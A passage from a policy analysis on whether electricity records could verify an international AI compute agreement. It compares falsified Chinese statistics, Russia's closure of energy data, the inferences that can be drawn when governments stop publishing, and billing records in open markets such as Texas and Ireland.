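In 2012, by contrast, officials were under pressure to hide a fall in electricity use. The economy was slowing just as the Party prepared to change its leadership, and officials awaiting promotion wanted good numbers. According to the Taipei Times, power executives said that local and provincial officials had stopped plant managers from reporting the full slump to Beijing. One executive with access to grid data said that electricity use in Shandong and Jiangsu had fallen by more than 10% in May from a year earlier. An economist with ties to the NBS said that cities and provinces across the country were reporting flat or slightly rising use.

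The evidence is suggestive but limited. Most of the witnesses were anonymous, and the NBS denied that anyone had overstated economic data. Coal stocks at the port of Qinhuangdao had reached a record 9.5 million tonnes, which could reflect a fall in power demand, but also a good year for hydropower or too many coal deliveries. If the executives were right, the figure sent to Beijing was false but the company's own data still showed the slump, which is encouraging for a verifier with a source inside the grid.

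Local officials found another method in early 2020, when Beijing wanted factories to reopen after the first coronavirus lockdown and began checking their electricity use. Caixin's *Lights Are On but No One's Working* (2020) describes a district of Hangzhou where officials told plants to leave their machines idling all day and offices to keep the air conditioning on. The city's target was 75% of its power use on 8 January. A local civil servant estimated that only 40% of business in one industrial park had really resumed. A news report reposted by Energy Bulletin found that at least three cities in the province had given factories power-use targets.

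The meter readings in Hangzhou were presumably correct, because companies used the electricity and paid for it. This suggests that district officials either could not get the readings changed or thought it too risky. That is modest evidence that the billing system can withstand pressure from such officials, but it does not show whether the system would withstand an order from the top of the grid company.

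In 2012 and 2020, officials wanted electricity use to look higher than normal business would have made it. An undeclared site would require hiding electricity that somebody had consumed, which neither case involved. The coal returns are a better guide to that kind of falsehood, and officials succeeded in that case for several years.

### Whether Beijing falsifies the national figures

Much of the case against the central government starts from a comparison of electricity use with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he preferred electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. After the remark leaked, *The Economist* combined the three into a "Li Keqiang index", and comparing electricity use with growth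 became a common test of Chinese statistics.

The test's most dramatic result came during the global financial crisis. At the beginning of 2009, China's electricity production was about 10% lower than a year earlier, yet official GDP growth had slowed only to 6.8% in the last quarter of 2008. In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) thought this looked like manipulation of the GDP figure. But a single divergence at a politically convenient moment could have other causes, such as a slump in the heavy industries that use the most power, so he looked for more cases in the provinces.

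For each province and year from 2000 to 2009, Wallace subtracted growth in electricity consumption from growth in GDP. He tested whether the difference was larger in years when the province changed its governor or Party secretary, because officials seeking promotion have most to gain from good figures then. His controls included industrial growth, income per person and the size of the service sector. In years of turnover, reported GDP growth was about one percentage point higher relative to electricity growth. Quarterly data for 2001 to 2008, which used electricity production instead of consumption, showed an effect of 1 to just over 1.5 points.

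The pattern is hard to explain by chance, but it has other possible causes. Leaders might stimulate the real economy before they move on, through activities that need little electricity. The effect remained when Wallace accounted for growth in services and construction, the most likely of these activities. He also doubts that the whole statistical system is invented, because it would be odd for invented figures to show faster growth in exactly the provinces and years where leaders were changing.

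The study is of limited use to a verifier for two reasons. It covers provincial figures, so it is better evidence of local officials deceiving Beijing than of Beijing deceiving the world. It also detects only a gap between the GDP and electricity series, so it cannot show which is false. Wallace follows Li in assuming that the GDP series is false, on the grounds that electricity data went "relatively unnoticed" and officials had less reason to interfere with it.

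The economist Carsten Holz defended the national figures, with reservations, in *The Quality of China's GDP Statistics* (2014). He did not find the supposed evidence of falsification compelling, and he found few of the irregular digit patterns that invented numbers often contain. But he also concluded that the NBS had ample room to falsify GDP and that some kinds of manipulation would be virtually undetectable. The bureau may therefore have falsified little, or it may have known how to avoid leaving traces. An economist would naturally assume the first, but a verifier cannot rely on that assumption so easily, because the figures would look clean either way.

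The strongest evidence of central interference is how smooth the official growth figures used to be. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds an alternative measure of growth from many series, including industrial production, retail sales and other countries' reported exports to China. By this measure, growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while official growth stayed close to a gentle downward path. Since the start of the pandemic, however, the two measures have moved closely together.

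For *Measurement Muddle*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, interviewed 15 economists about Chinese data. One sceptic said that "as soon as an index becomes popular, it gets manipulated", citing the Li Keqiang index, which includes electricity consumption. Two of the 15 dismissed the official GDP data entirely, two endorsed them, and most held views in between. One doubted that the statisticians had the skill to adjust everything at once, which would mean a patient analyst could still find contradictions.

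That hope depends on different offices continuing to publish conflicting figures. Provincial GDP figures used to add up to more than the national total, but CSIS reports that the gap has essentially disappeared. Perhaps local officials have less reason to exaggerate, or Beijing now inspects them more strictly. More cynically, Beijing may want every distortion to match. Outsiders would see matching figures whether the coordination was honest or dishonest.

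### The assessments of 2025 and 2026

Estimates of China's growth in 2025 differ widely. The NBS reported 5.0%, matching the government's target of about 5%. The Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies put growth roughly one percentage point lower, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026). Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated 2.5–3%, according to Alchempro's *China's real GDP estimated to grow 2.5-3% in 2025* (2025). Using data through the end of 2024, the Federal Reserve economists behind the alternative measure had concluded that recent official growth was not overstated.

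Rhodium Group's main objection in *China's Economy* concerns investment. Official investment in fixed assets was 11% lower in July to November 2025 than in the same months of 2024, before adjusting for prices. Yet in the official GDP accounts, investment still added 0.9 percentage points to growth in the third quarter. The two series measure somewhat different things, but Rhodium thinks the National Bureau of Statistics has offered no convincing explanation. Someone checking for false figures would look for this kind of contradiction, and the bureau itself published both series.

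Official electricity consumption rose by 5% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China's Solar Power Generation Overtakes Wind for First Time* (2026). This does not refute Rhodium, although it appears to support the official growth rate, because electricity use can grow faster than the economy. Based on figures Xinhua reported, electric vehicle charging and internet data services together accounted for about a sixth of the growth in national consumption in the first half of 2026. A driver who switches from petrol to electricity adds to power demand without adding much to GDP.

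The link between electricity use and economic growth is therefore too loose for a verifier to use GDP to check electricity figures. A 1% error in national consumption would equal a steady load of more than 11 GW. Economists who disagree about growth by two percentage points could not detect that a 1 GW data centre, or even several, had been left out of the figures.

Outsiders now watch China's electricity figures too. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco includes electricity production among the eight indicators in its tracker of the Chinese economy, which Poleg reproduces. Chinese state media now publicize the figures. In *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, Chu (2026) calls electricity consumption a key barometer of the economy. If officials adjust whatever outsiders watch, the reason for trusting these figures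 has been weakening for some time, independently of AI.

### A reputation earned when little depended on it

Wasil and colleagues mention the use of energy data to test Chinese growth figures as a precedent for power-based verification, but the history of that test should make a verifier cautious. According to CSIS, the economist Thomas Rawski drew on energy data from around the time of the Asian financial crisis and concluded that real growth was probably no more than a third of what China claimed. Local officials were leaving coal from supposedly closed mines out of the statistics in those years, so unreported coal may explain some of the gap he found between real and claimed growth. Sinton calculated that even if total energy use had not dropped after 1997, China's energy use per unit of output would still have fallen, unless growth was as low as Rawski argued.

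Electricity data still had a good reputation after these arguments, and it was probably deserved. The grid companies needed accurate data to bill their customers, the central government needed it to plan power stations, and neither had much to gain from a false national figure. An AI agreement would give the central government something to gain from false figures, so the good record is weak evidence that the data would be accurate under an agreement.

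When local officials hid coal, the central government wanted to know the truth and eventually paid for a census to find it. If the central government were hiding a data centre, the census-takers would be working for the government that was hiding it. Correction has also been slow even when the government wanted to correct the figures. The 2015 revision changed figures as far back as 2000, whereas a forbidden training run could be over within days.

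A verifier could still use the old record to learn what ordinary error looks like. It could collect the published series before an agreement takes effect, note how far the NBS, NEA and CEC figures normally differ, and have the parties write the definitions and base-year values into the text. A party would then have to explain in advance any later redefinition like the one for farming in 2018. This would make it harder to rewrite past figures afterwards, as some provinces did to meet their energy targets, but it would not expose a state that had lowered its figures before it signed.

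## When governments stop publishing energy data

A verifier can learn the usual errors in a government's data only while the government keeps publishing it. Russia has been closing its energy statistics one group at a time since 2022, and it extended the closures to electricity in December 2026. None of the official reasons concerned AI.

### Russia's fuel figures

CDU TEK, a data office under Russia's Energy Ministry, used to supply monthly figures on individual oil and gas companies. In early April 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, it stopped disclosing crude output by producer and several sets of export figures. On 24 June it also stopped disclosing data on gas production by company, refinery output, drilling and coal deliveries, according to Interfax's *CDU TEK stops disclosing data on gas, coal, oil refining, drilling* (2022). Its parent agency said that under sanctions, outsiders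 could use such data to pressure companies.

A year later, on 26 April 2023, the prime minister signed an order suspending national figures for oil and gas output until April 2024, and the government gave no official reason (Meduza, *Russia stops reporting official oil and gas extraction data*, 2023). Rosstat, the state statistics service, then left oil out of its quarterly report but still released gas production (TASS, *Russia to stop publicizing oil and gas production statistics*, 2023). The government renewed the order in March 2024 with a clause that lets the prime minister and his deputies make exceptions (TASS, *Russia extends suspension of oil statistics publications until April 2025*, 2024). In April 2025 it renewed the order until April 2026, and Rosstat was still publishing gas output (TASS, *Cabinet extends suspension of oil, gas statistics publication until April 1, 2026*, 2025).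 A further renewal extends the nominally temporary suspension, now more than three years old, to 1 April 2027 (Interfax, *Russian govt extends prohibition on disclosing oil and gas production statistics*, 2026).

Russia stopped publishing petrol production data in May 2024, after Ukrainian drones had been setting refineries on fire since March. Rosstat's last figures showed monthly output falling from 3.8 million tonnes in January to 3.4 million in April. According to Interfax's *Russia stops publishing data on gasoline production* (2024), the Energy Ministry justified the decision by saying that "unscrupulous participants" could use the data to manipulate the market. That may be true, but Ukraine could also have used the monthly total to judge how well its attacks were working.

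In August 2024 Rosstat stopped publishing production data for diesel, fuel oil and the remaining oil products. The ministry again blamed market speculation, according to Interfax's *Russia completely stops disclosing data on oil product production* (2024). Rosstat still published percentage changes in the combined output of coke and oil products, which fell 2.7% year on year in July. An analyst could apply those percentages to an older total to estimate combined output, but could no longer tell a shortage of petrol from a shortage of diesel.

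Until September 2026, the Russian government had mostly told its own offices to stop publishing energy data. A decree that Vladimir Putin signed that month also bans the media and websites from publishing it, though it sets no penalties and exempts what energy companies disclose themselves, according to Meduza's *Putin bans online publication of fuel export and oil refinery processing data* (2026). The official reason was "unfriendly" conduct by the West, but Reuters, cited by Meduza, reported that the decree was meant to make compliance with sanctions harder to monitor. The list of restricted subjects fits that aim, since it includes delivery routes, sea terminals and export cargo handling times, according to *Putin Approves List of Restricted Energy-Sector Data* (2026) in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In October the government confirmed that the ban covers data on oil and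 oil products, according to Kommersant's *Government Specifies What Falls under the Ban on Publishing Energy Data* (2026).

### Russia's electricity figures

Electricity data stayed open longer and were surprisingly useful. On 10 September 2026 the head of the Siberian branch of the System Operator, the company that balances Russia's grid, said that data centres in Siberia had used 3.6 TWh less over the past 12 months. Prime's *Electricity Use by Data Centres in Siberia Falls by 3.6 Billion kWh* (2026) reports that he linked the fall to a ban on cryptocurrency mining in the south-east of the region, in force since January 2025. The drop equals a steady load of about 410 MW. The operator therefore counts data centres separately, at least in Siberia, and can detect a change of a few hundred megawatts. A verifier would want this series for every region, to look for increases in load.

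On 14 October the chairman of Russia's System Operator was still discussing national electricity demand in public. He expected it to fall by 0.5% in 2026, from 1,161 TWh in 2025, according to Kommersant's *Fall of 0.5% in Russia's Electricity Use Forecast for 2026* (2026).

Less than two months later, the government banned the operator from publishing consumption figures or data on how the grid is running. *Russia Restricts Access to Information on the Operation of Its Power System* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, reports that the order takes effect on 10 December 2026 and is backdated to 1 September. Both statements above therefore fall within the period it covers, although newspapers had already printed them. The order also restricts data on the location and technical details of power plants, their return from repairs, supply contracts and investment plans. Teraz.sk's *Russia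 Bans Publication of Data on Its Energy Sector* (2026) gives much the same list.

The stated reason for withholding the data is the security of the power system, which is a good reason for most of the items on the list. *The Kremlin Fears Attention* (24 Kanal, 2026) notes that Russia and Ukraine keep striking each other's energy facilities, and knowing which plants are coming back from repair would help an attacker choose the next target. A national consumption total wouldn't help with choosing targets, though it might help Ukraine estimate the damage.

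The government may also have closed the total to hide an economic slump. The Institute for Energy and Finance, a Russian research body that DSnews cites, calls electricity consumption one of the most timely indicators of the economy. Consumption had been falling year on year since the spring, by 2.4% in July and 2.2% in September. In 2025 it fell by 1.1% while official GDP grew by 1%, but weather and the calendar account for most of that fall. Without them it was 0.3%, which casts less doubt on the GDP figure. In 2026 some of the decline also came from the mining ban, since the 3.6 TWh lost in Siberia is 0.3% of national consumption. Alternatively, the drafters may simply have closed everything the operator published. Neither explanation is evidence for or against undeclared computing.

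Losing the national total would hurt a verifier more in Russia than in China, because a 1 GW site would add about 0.75% to Russia's consumption but only 0.09% to China's. Someone watching the Russian total for a few years might have noticed an increase that needed explaining, though this would not have proved that such a site existed.

### A missing figure in China

China's National Energy Administration (NEA) has left out individual figures without announcing a policy of secrecy. On 28 June 2024 the NEA published its monthly statistics without the utilisation hours of wind and solar plants, which are a plant type's output divided by its capacity. It gave only the average for all power sources. Dialogue Earth's *Clean energy use data missing from gov release* lists the last figures before the gap, for January to April. Wind plants ran for the equivalent of 789 hours at full power, down 77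 from a year earlier, and solar plants for 373, down 42.

Later data from the China Electricity Council (CEC) showed that a commentator on the social network WeChat had raised a false alarm by suggesting that the agency dropped the numbers because they kept getting worse. The guess was reasonable, because the grid was struggling to absorb power from new wind and solar bases. In May the government had lowered its target for the share of that power the grid should use, from 95% to 90% in some areas. If a country closed all its data sources at once, such a correction might never come.

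### What analysts used instead of the fuel data

A leak of Russia's classified oil statistics has been the most precise substitute for published ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia sharply reduces oil production as US sanctions impact export demand* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Bloomberg cited a person familiar with the classified figures, who put December crude output at 9.326 million barrels a day, over 100,000 less than the month before. A leak like this can be exact, but it is only as accurate as the official record, and no more figures come out once the source stops supplying them.

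Forecasts can reveal figures that a statistics office withholds. Euronext's *Russia cuts expected 2026 oil output* (2026) describes a draft government forecast that puts production of oil and condensate (a light oil that comes up with natural gas) at 511.4 million tonnes in 2025. At about 7.3 barrels per tonne, that is 10.2 million barrels a day. The leaked figure is 0.9 million barrels a day lower, but it covers only crude and only one month, so condensate could plausibly explain most of the difference. The two figures are roughly consistent, though both come from the same government.

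Analysts outside the Russian government have tracked the oil directly. Tankers broadcast their positions for safety, so analysts can see when one loads at a Russian port and estimate its cargo from its size and how low it sits in the water. This method misses ships that turn off their signals and all the oil that Russia uses at home. Satellites can detect fire damage and the flames where oil fields and refineries burn off gas, but they are better at showing whether a refinery is running than how much petrol it makes.

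Buyers' customs records are another source of data. Starostina (2022) warned in *Secret Economy* that they often give an incomplete picture of oil, because traders mix Russian Urals crude with other grades and the statistics then list it under another name.

It is hard to tell how accurate such estimates were, because the official monthly figures are still secret. They seem to have got the direction right. Meduza reports that various estimates put Russian refining in 2026 at a 20-year low, and the draft forecast projects that fuel exports will fall by 27.3 million tonnes that year, or about 22%. Estimates that get the direction right are good enough for judging whether sanctions or drone attacks are working.

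Even if outsiders could estimate Russia's electricity consumption as accurately as the leaked figure for December's oil output, they could miss a data centre as big as the largest AI site in Epoch AI's catalogue. The leak reported a change of about 1% in oil output. An error of 1% in Russia's electricity consumption would be 11.6 TWh a year, or a steady 1.3 GW, which is more than that site's computing equipment draws.

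Outside analysts probably can't estimate a country's electricity use as accurately as its oil exports, because electricity leaves fewer traces abroad. Russian oil passes through foreign ports to foreign buyers, and Russia cannot order either to withhold information about it. Most electricity is used in the country that generates it. Neighbouring grids record power that crosses the border, but an undeclared site uses its power domestically, so no foreign company has a bill for it.

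Analysts can instead estimate the output of each region's power stations from the gas they burn, since Russia generates much of its electricity from gas. This became much harder in June 2022, when CDU TEK closed data that included gas consumption by region and industry, four years before the government closed the electricity figures. Analysts can still observe the plants by satellite, which no decree can stop, but this measures supply and cannot identify the customer.

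Electricity consumption had itself been a substitute for other missing numbers. By mid-2025 Rosstat was leaving out inflation-adjusted retail sales, and analysts at the state-owned bank PSB had to estimate them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Limits Access to Key Economic and Demographic Data Amid Downturn Concerns* (2025). Rosstat had also withheld causes of death, which outsiders could have used to estimate military casualties. A figure seems to be at risk of being withheld once outsiders use it to infer something the state wants to hide, as they would use electricity data under an AI agreement.

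### What silence proves

In theory, silence should give a violator away, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four states have 0, 1, 2 and 3 GW of undeclared load, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all four stay silent, a verifier that knows only the range will assume an average of 1.5 GW for each. The states with 0 and 1 GW will both publish, because their true figures are lower than that. The verifier will then assume 2.5 GW for each of the remaining two, so the state with 2 GW will publish as well. That leaves only the state with 3 GW silent, and the verifier can infer its load from its silence.

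The argument that silence is suspicious holds only if disclosure does a state no harm, which isn't true for Russia. A government that expects air strikes or sanctions may prefer some suspicion to publishing its grid data, whether or not it has anything to hide about AI. Ukraine has at least as good a reason to keep its grid data private. Open electricity markets also keep individual customers' data confidential. Once some honest states withhold data, silence looks less suspicious, so other honest states have less reason to publish.

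Inferring a violation when a government stops publishing electricity data assumes that an honest state could prove its compliance by publishing. A figure from a state-integrated utility does not prove compliance, so an honest state may gain little by publishing it.

Observers also cannot tell from a missing figure whether it was favorable or unfavorable. A source at Rosstat told Starostina that the authorities conceal both weak points and strong ones, and that they had no duty to publish economic statistics at all. The federal plan for statistics specifies which ministry calculates each indicator but does not require anyone to release the result.

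Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that missing duty matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a verifier starts with a 5% suspicion that a state has an undeclared site. It thinks that a violator would withhold its electricity data 90% of the time and a compliant state 60% of the time, because of war, sanctions or habit. If the state is silent, the probability that it is a violator is

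(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7%.

This barely changes the probability of a violation. If an agreement obliges the parties to publish, and a compliant state fails to do so only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.045 / 0.0925, or about 49%. The probability rises because compliant states now withhold data less often, while the violator withholds it as often as before.

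A probability of 49% would justify an inspection but not an accusation, because about half of the states that stopped publishing would be innocent. This estimate is probably still too optimistic, because it assumes that a violator would openly break the duty to publish when it could instead publish a false figure. The table adds that case and one in which the agreement lets states withhold data for security reasons.

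| Case | Violator stays silent | Compliant state stays silent | Probability of violation after silence | Probability of violation after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Duty to publish | 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| Duty with a security exemption | 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Duty, but most violators publish false figures | 30% | 5% | 24% | 3.7% |

A security exemption removes most of the benefit of a duty to publish energy data, but Russia and Ukraine would be unlikely to sign without one during a war. If most violators publish false figures, the verifier learns less when a government withholds data and almost nothing when it publishes, since publication lowers the estimated probability of a violation only from 5% to 3.7%. The duty is still worth having because false figures, unlike missing ones, must agree with other records. But its value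 depends on how well the verifier can detect false figures.

Baker and colleagues propose presuming that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. This proposal also depends on how honest states behave, and it would be fair only if the agreement gave them an acceptable way to comply. They could, for example, give the data to the verifier in confidence and a few months late. Old totals are of little use for choosing targets, but they would still help the verifier because a large data centre will usually still be there when the figures arrive. A compliant state would then have less excuse for withholding its data, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. The host state could still end the arrangement, as some governments have done with nuclear inspections by removing the inspectors' equipment.

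But confidential data would be harder to check than published data. According to 24 Kanal, Ukrainian military intelligence claims that Russia classified its refinery output partly to give potential buyers false figures. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to make this claim, but the method would work, because a buyer cannot compare a private figure with a public series that no longer exists. A verifier that accepted electricity data in confidence would be in a similar position. It could partly protect itself by keeping copies of everything the state published before the closure, and by insisting that its own analysts see the hourly and regional data behind each total.

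## Open electricity markets compared with state-run utilities

A verifier could trust electricity records more readily if companies outside the host government kept their own copies and lost money whenever a figure was wrong. Open electricity markets produce such copies through billing. Competing companies generate the power, a separate company runs the wires, and competing retailers sell the power to customers. Generators want payment for everything they sent out, and retailers don't want to pay for electricity their customers never used. A market operator collects from the retailers and pays the generators, so its accounts have to balance.

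### How Texas settles one day's electricity

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and the wholesale market for most of the state. Regulated wires companies read customers' meters and may not sell electricity where retailers compete. ERCOT works out who owes whom for each day of trading. Under *Section 9* (2026), the settlement chapter of its market rules, ERCOT issues an initial statement after five days, a final one after 55 and a "true-up" after 180, so late or corrected meter readings can still change the bill.

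An early version of the chapter, ERCOT's *Section 9* (2004), lists the data behind each statement, including the electricity used by each retailer's customers, the output of the generators, and "unaccounted for energy". A verifier would look first at this last figure, which is the generation left after ERCOT subtracts metered use and estimated losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that generators in a small market deliver 48,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day and the operator estimates losses at 2,000 MWh. Customers must have used the other 46,000 MWh. One of them is a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW, but its meter record shows only 40 MW. The missing 60 MW adds up to 1,440 MWh over the day that no retailer has bought. The generators still expect payment, so the operator divides the cost among the retailers. A retailer with a third of the market pays for 480 MWh that its customers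 never used. At $40 per MWh, it loses $19,200 a day, or about $7 million a year, so it has a strong reason to investigate the discrepancy.

In Texas, as in China, one company reads the customer's meter, so the retailer and the market operator would both repeat a false reading. Separate meters at the power plants measure the same electricity and would reveal the error. This check works less well for small sites. A 10 MW data centre uses 240 MWh a day, which is as much as a 12% error in estimating losses in the example.

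Settlement also doesn't test what a customer does, so no retailer loses anything if the wires company records a data centre as a warehouse. The market gives a verifier independent evidence only of how much electricity customers used.

Elexon's *Section U*, part of the British settlement code, requires a company that thinks a past figure is wrong to raise a formal dispute, and it requires companies to keep at least 40 months of data to support such disputes. Suppliers must settle 99% of the energy from half-hourly meters on actual readings, according to Elexon's *Supplier Guidance on Achieving and Maintaining 99%*. A verifier with a right to the records could therefore compare copies from rival companies three years after a forbidden training run, although the run could finish before the first settlement statement came out.

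Texas also has an independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, which reports to the state regulator every month. After a winter emergency, the monitor found that ERCOT's operators had skipped a step in the software and that ERCOT had therefore paid generators for reserve power they had not provided, according to Electricity Forum. The generators gained from the mistake, so they had no reason to point it out. An outside monitor is needed to catch errors that cost nobody in the market money, or that cost only the public.

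### Grid data that anyone can look up

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs ten surveys of the companies that produce, carry and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). One of them is daily and collects hourly demand for each of several dozen grid areas. Others cover individual power plants.

Grid operators also publish how much new load customers have asked to connect. By December 2025 ERCOT was tracking requests from large customers for about 226 GW, up from 63 GW in 2024, and data centres accounted for 73% of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). Developers will never build much of that. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Department of Energy told federal regulators that somebody should continuously track whether each project enters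 service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The department wanted this tracking so that the right customers pay for new power plants, but a verifier would want the same information.

Local permits are often more revealing than grid data because they name a site. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated the size of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio from gas-turbine permits, land-use maps and aerial images. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) compiled facility-level information on 403 very large US sites and estimated that they used at least 2.1% of the country's electricity. A government laboratory estimated that all US data centres used 4.4%. The years and definitions differ, but outsiders seem to have located sites that use roughly half of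 the total.

In the European Union, a 2013 regulation requires grid operators to send data to a public website run by their association, ENTSO-E. The site shows total consumption in each price zone shortly after the hour and, five days later, the output of each generating unit of 100 MW or more. It also publishes outages at large consumers, but only as a total for each zone.

EU law goes further. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report its energy use each year. That threshold, enough for about 400 to 500 H100-equivalents, is far below the size at which Scher and colleagues expect power monitoring to help. But the EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals from these reports, and data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. China's energy balance similarly leaves out the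 military.

### What the open records leave out

None of these sources lists large customers' electricity use. American utilities generally treat a customer's consumption as confidential, and Truthout's *Crypto mining may use more electricity than the entire state of Washington* reports that private contracts with local utilities often hide the figures for bigger sites. Companies disclose little themselves. *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026) cites a review of 13 major AI data centre operators, of which only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of their other operations. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of the companies surveyed by a state agency responded.

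Even grid operators may lack measurements from the site itself. A voltage disturbance in Virginia once made 60 data centres switch to their own generators at the same time, which forced operators to reduce power plant output quickly. Maksimov notes that engineers can usually study such events only from recordings taken near the data centres, because most large customers have no real-time monitoring that the operator can use.

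Developers are also secretive about their plans, usually to keep land prices down. They commonly ask local officials and utilities to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they buy land through unfamiliar companies under code names. Early discussions of Project Sail, a nine-building data centre campus in Coweta County, Georgia, concerned rezoning farmland for "light industrial" use, according to Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center*. This secrecy mostly delays discovery, since a new substation still has to go through planning.

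Sites that generate their own power are a harder problem, because neither the settlement system nor a retailer records electricity that never enters the grid. The Congressional Research Service reports that 11 cryptocurrency mining operators in New York used about 7.7 TWh, of which 1.6 TWh came from on-site generators. A bill before Congress would require data centres above 50 MW to be able to generate all their own electricity. It aims to protect other customers from higher bills, but it could also remove the best-documented loads in the country from market records.

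Some of this generation still appears in reported data. The EIA tracked five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had set up operations. The plants' reported output rose sharply from 2021, as did the share of it used on site.

### The US government's search for cryptocurrency mines

The EIA tried to count U.S. cryptocurrency mines without access to customers' bills. Its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists the sources it used: trade publications, company accounts, news articles, internet searches, and miners' replies to letters from members of Congress. The agency found 137 sites this way. It established the maximum power of 101 of them (10,275 MW in total) and had both a location and a capacity for only 52.

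The EIA estimated that those 101 sites consumed about 70 TWh a year, assuming they ran at 80% of capacity. A second estimate, based on the Bitcoin network's worldwide computing power and the American share of it, ranged from 25 to 91 TWh, a spread equal to a steady load of 7.5 GW. The EIA started from press reports, whereas Chinese officials looking for mines in 2021 could start from the grid companies' records.

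In January 2024 the EIA obtained emergency clearance for a mandatory monthly survey, which Rowe (2024) says covered 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association sued on 22 February. A federal judge blocked the survey the next day and ordered the government not to share any answers it already had. By 1 March the two sides had settled, and the EIA agreed to destroy the data and to use the ordinary public-comment procedure for any similar survey, according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). The agency kept its legal power to conduct such surveys, but by April 2026 it had not tried again to survey cryptocurrency miners.

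The EIA moved more cautiously with data centres. In December 2025 its administrator reportedly announced plans for a data centre survey, and in March 2026 the agency launched three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia. It identified 196 companies there and asked each about at least one site, according to EIA (2026). The questions covered on-site generation as well as electricity use. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) promised a second round in at least three more states and, later, a mandatory national survey.

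On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed the national version, an annual survey of every data centre with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. It expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that the notice doesn't specify whether answering will be compulsory. The agency would publish only aggregates under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. That law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's answers for non-statistical purposes, so the EIA could not simply pass them to a foreign inspectorate.

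If two measures go ahead, the US government may soon have two sets of figures for many data centres, one from the data centre and one from its utility. Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to its regular survey of power companies, according to SunMedia's *US Plans Survey of Data Centre Electricity Use* (2026). Federal regulators have also approved a register of customers of 50 MW or more in PJM, the grid region that includes northern Virginia. A verifier would learn more from comparing the two sets than from either alone, but would need a change in the law to see them.

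### Four electricity systems compared

State ownership alone is a fairly weak guide to how trustworthy the records are. The Irish state owns almost all of ESB, which generates electricity, sells it, and owns the network company that reads the meters. Its ownership is much like State Grid's, except that ESB also has power stations. But ESB competes with other suppliers in a wholesale market that Ireland shares with Northern Ireland, so a British regulator helps oversee that market. A procedure from the market operator, SEMO (2025), requires meter data on every generator and supplier for the first settlement and for two scheduled reruns. Ireland's statistics office has used ESB's readings to publish data centres' share of metered electricity, which was 22% in 2024.

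Abu Dhabi, where developers are building one of the world's largest AI campuses, has a single-buyer system, in which a government company buys the power plants' output under long contracts and sells it to distributors that the government also controls. Foreign firms own parts of many plants and foreign banks have lent to them, so people outside the emirate know what those plants produced. But there are no competing retailers who would notice that they were paying for electricity that someone else used and that is missing from the records.

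| Question | Texas | Ireland | Abu Dhabi | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a second copy? | ERCOT, generators, retailers | Market operator, rival suppliers and generators | Foreign plant owners and lenders, for generation only | Trading centres, retailers, generators, statistics offices |
| Who gains by exposing an error? | Retailers charged for missing energy | Rival suppliers | Plant owners, if they are underpaid | Retailers and customers, over their own bills |
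| Can the government order silence? | For defence sites, largely; for the whole market, only with a fight in court | In part, against EU law and a shared regulator | Yes for its own companies, less surely for foreign partners | Yes |

The situation in China is better than it was ten years ago, because many retailers would now lose money from a wrong bill. But they all depend on the grid company's meter, and a retailer that suspected a false figure would have to complain to regulators who answer to the same government as the grid company. These reforms do much more to protect Chinese companies from a careless or greedy grid company than to protect a foreign verifier from the Chinese government.

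### Whether openness makes an agreement lopsided

An American negotiator could object that the same duties would affect the two countries unequally in practice. Chinese analysts can read county permits, connection queues and company accounts in the United States, while American analysts get little Chinese data more detailed than provincial totals. The United States would therefore be far more exposed to accusations, whether true or false.

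That exposure already exists, though, and refusing to sign would not reduce it. An agreement could narrow the gap by specifying what each party must deliver, regardless of what it publishes at home. Each party could be required to list every load above 10 MW, with its address and purpose, and to accept more inspections if fewer independent parties hold copies of its records. China might well refuse the extra inspections. The gap in transparency would then be a reason for the United States to insist on them, because an agreement without them would in practice bind only the side whose electricity use others can check.

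China could draw up its declaration quickly because its large service companies already report their electricity use by name every quarter. The United States has no equivalent, and a lawsuit stopped its last attempt at mandatory reporting within a month. The American declaration would probably come later than China's but be easier to check.

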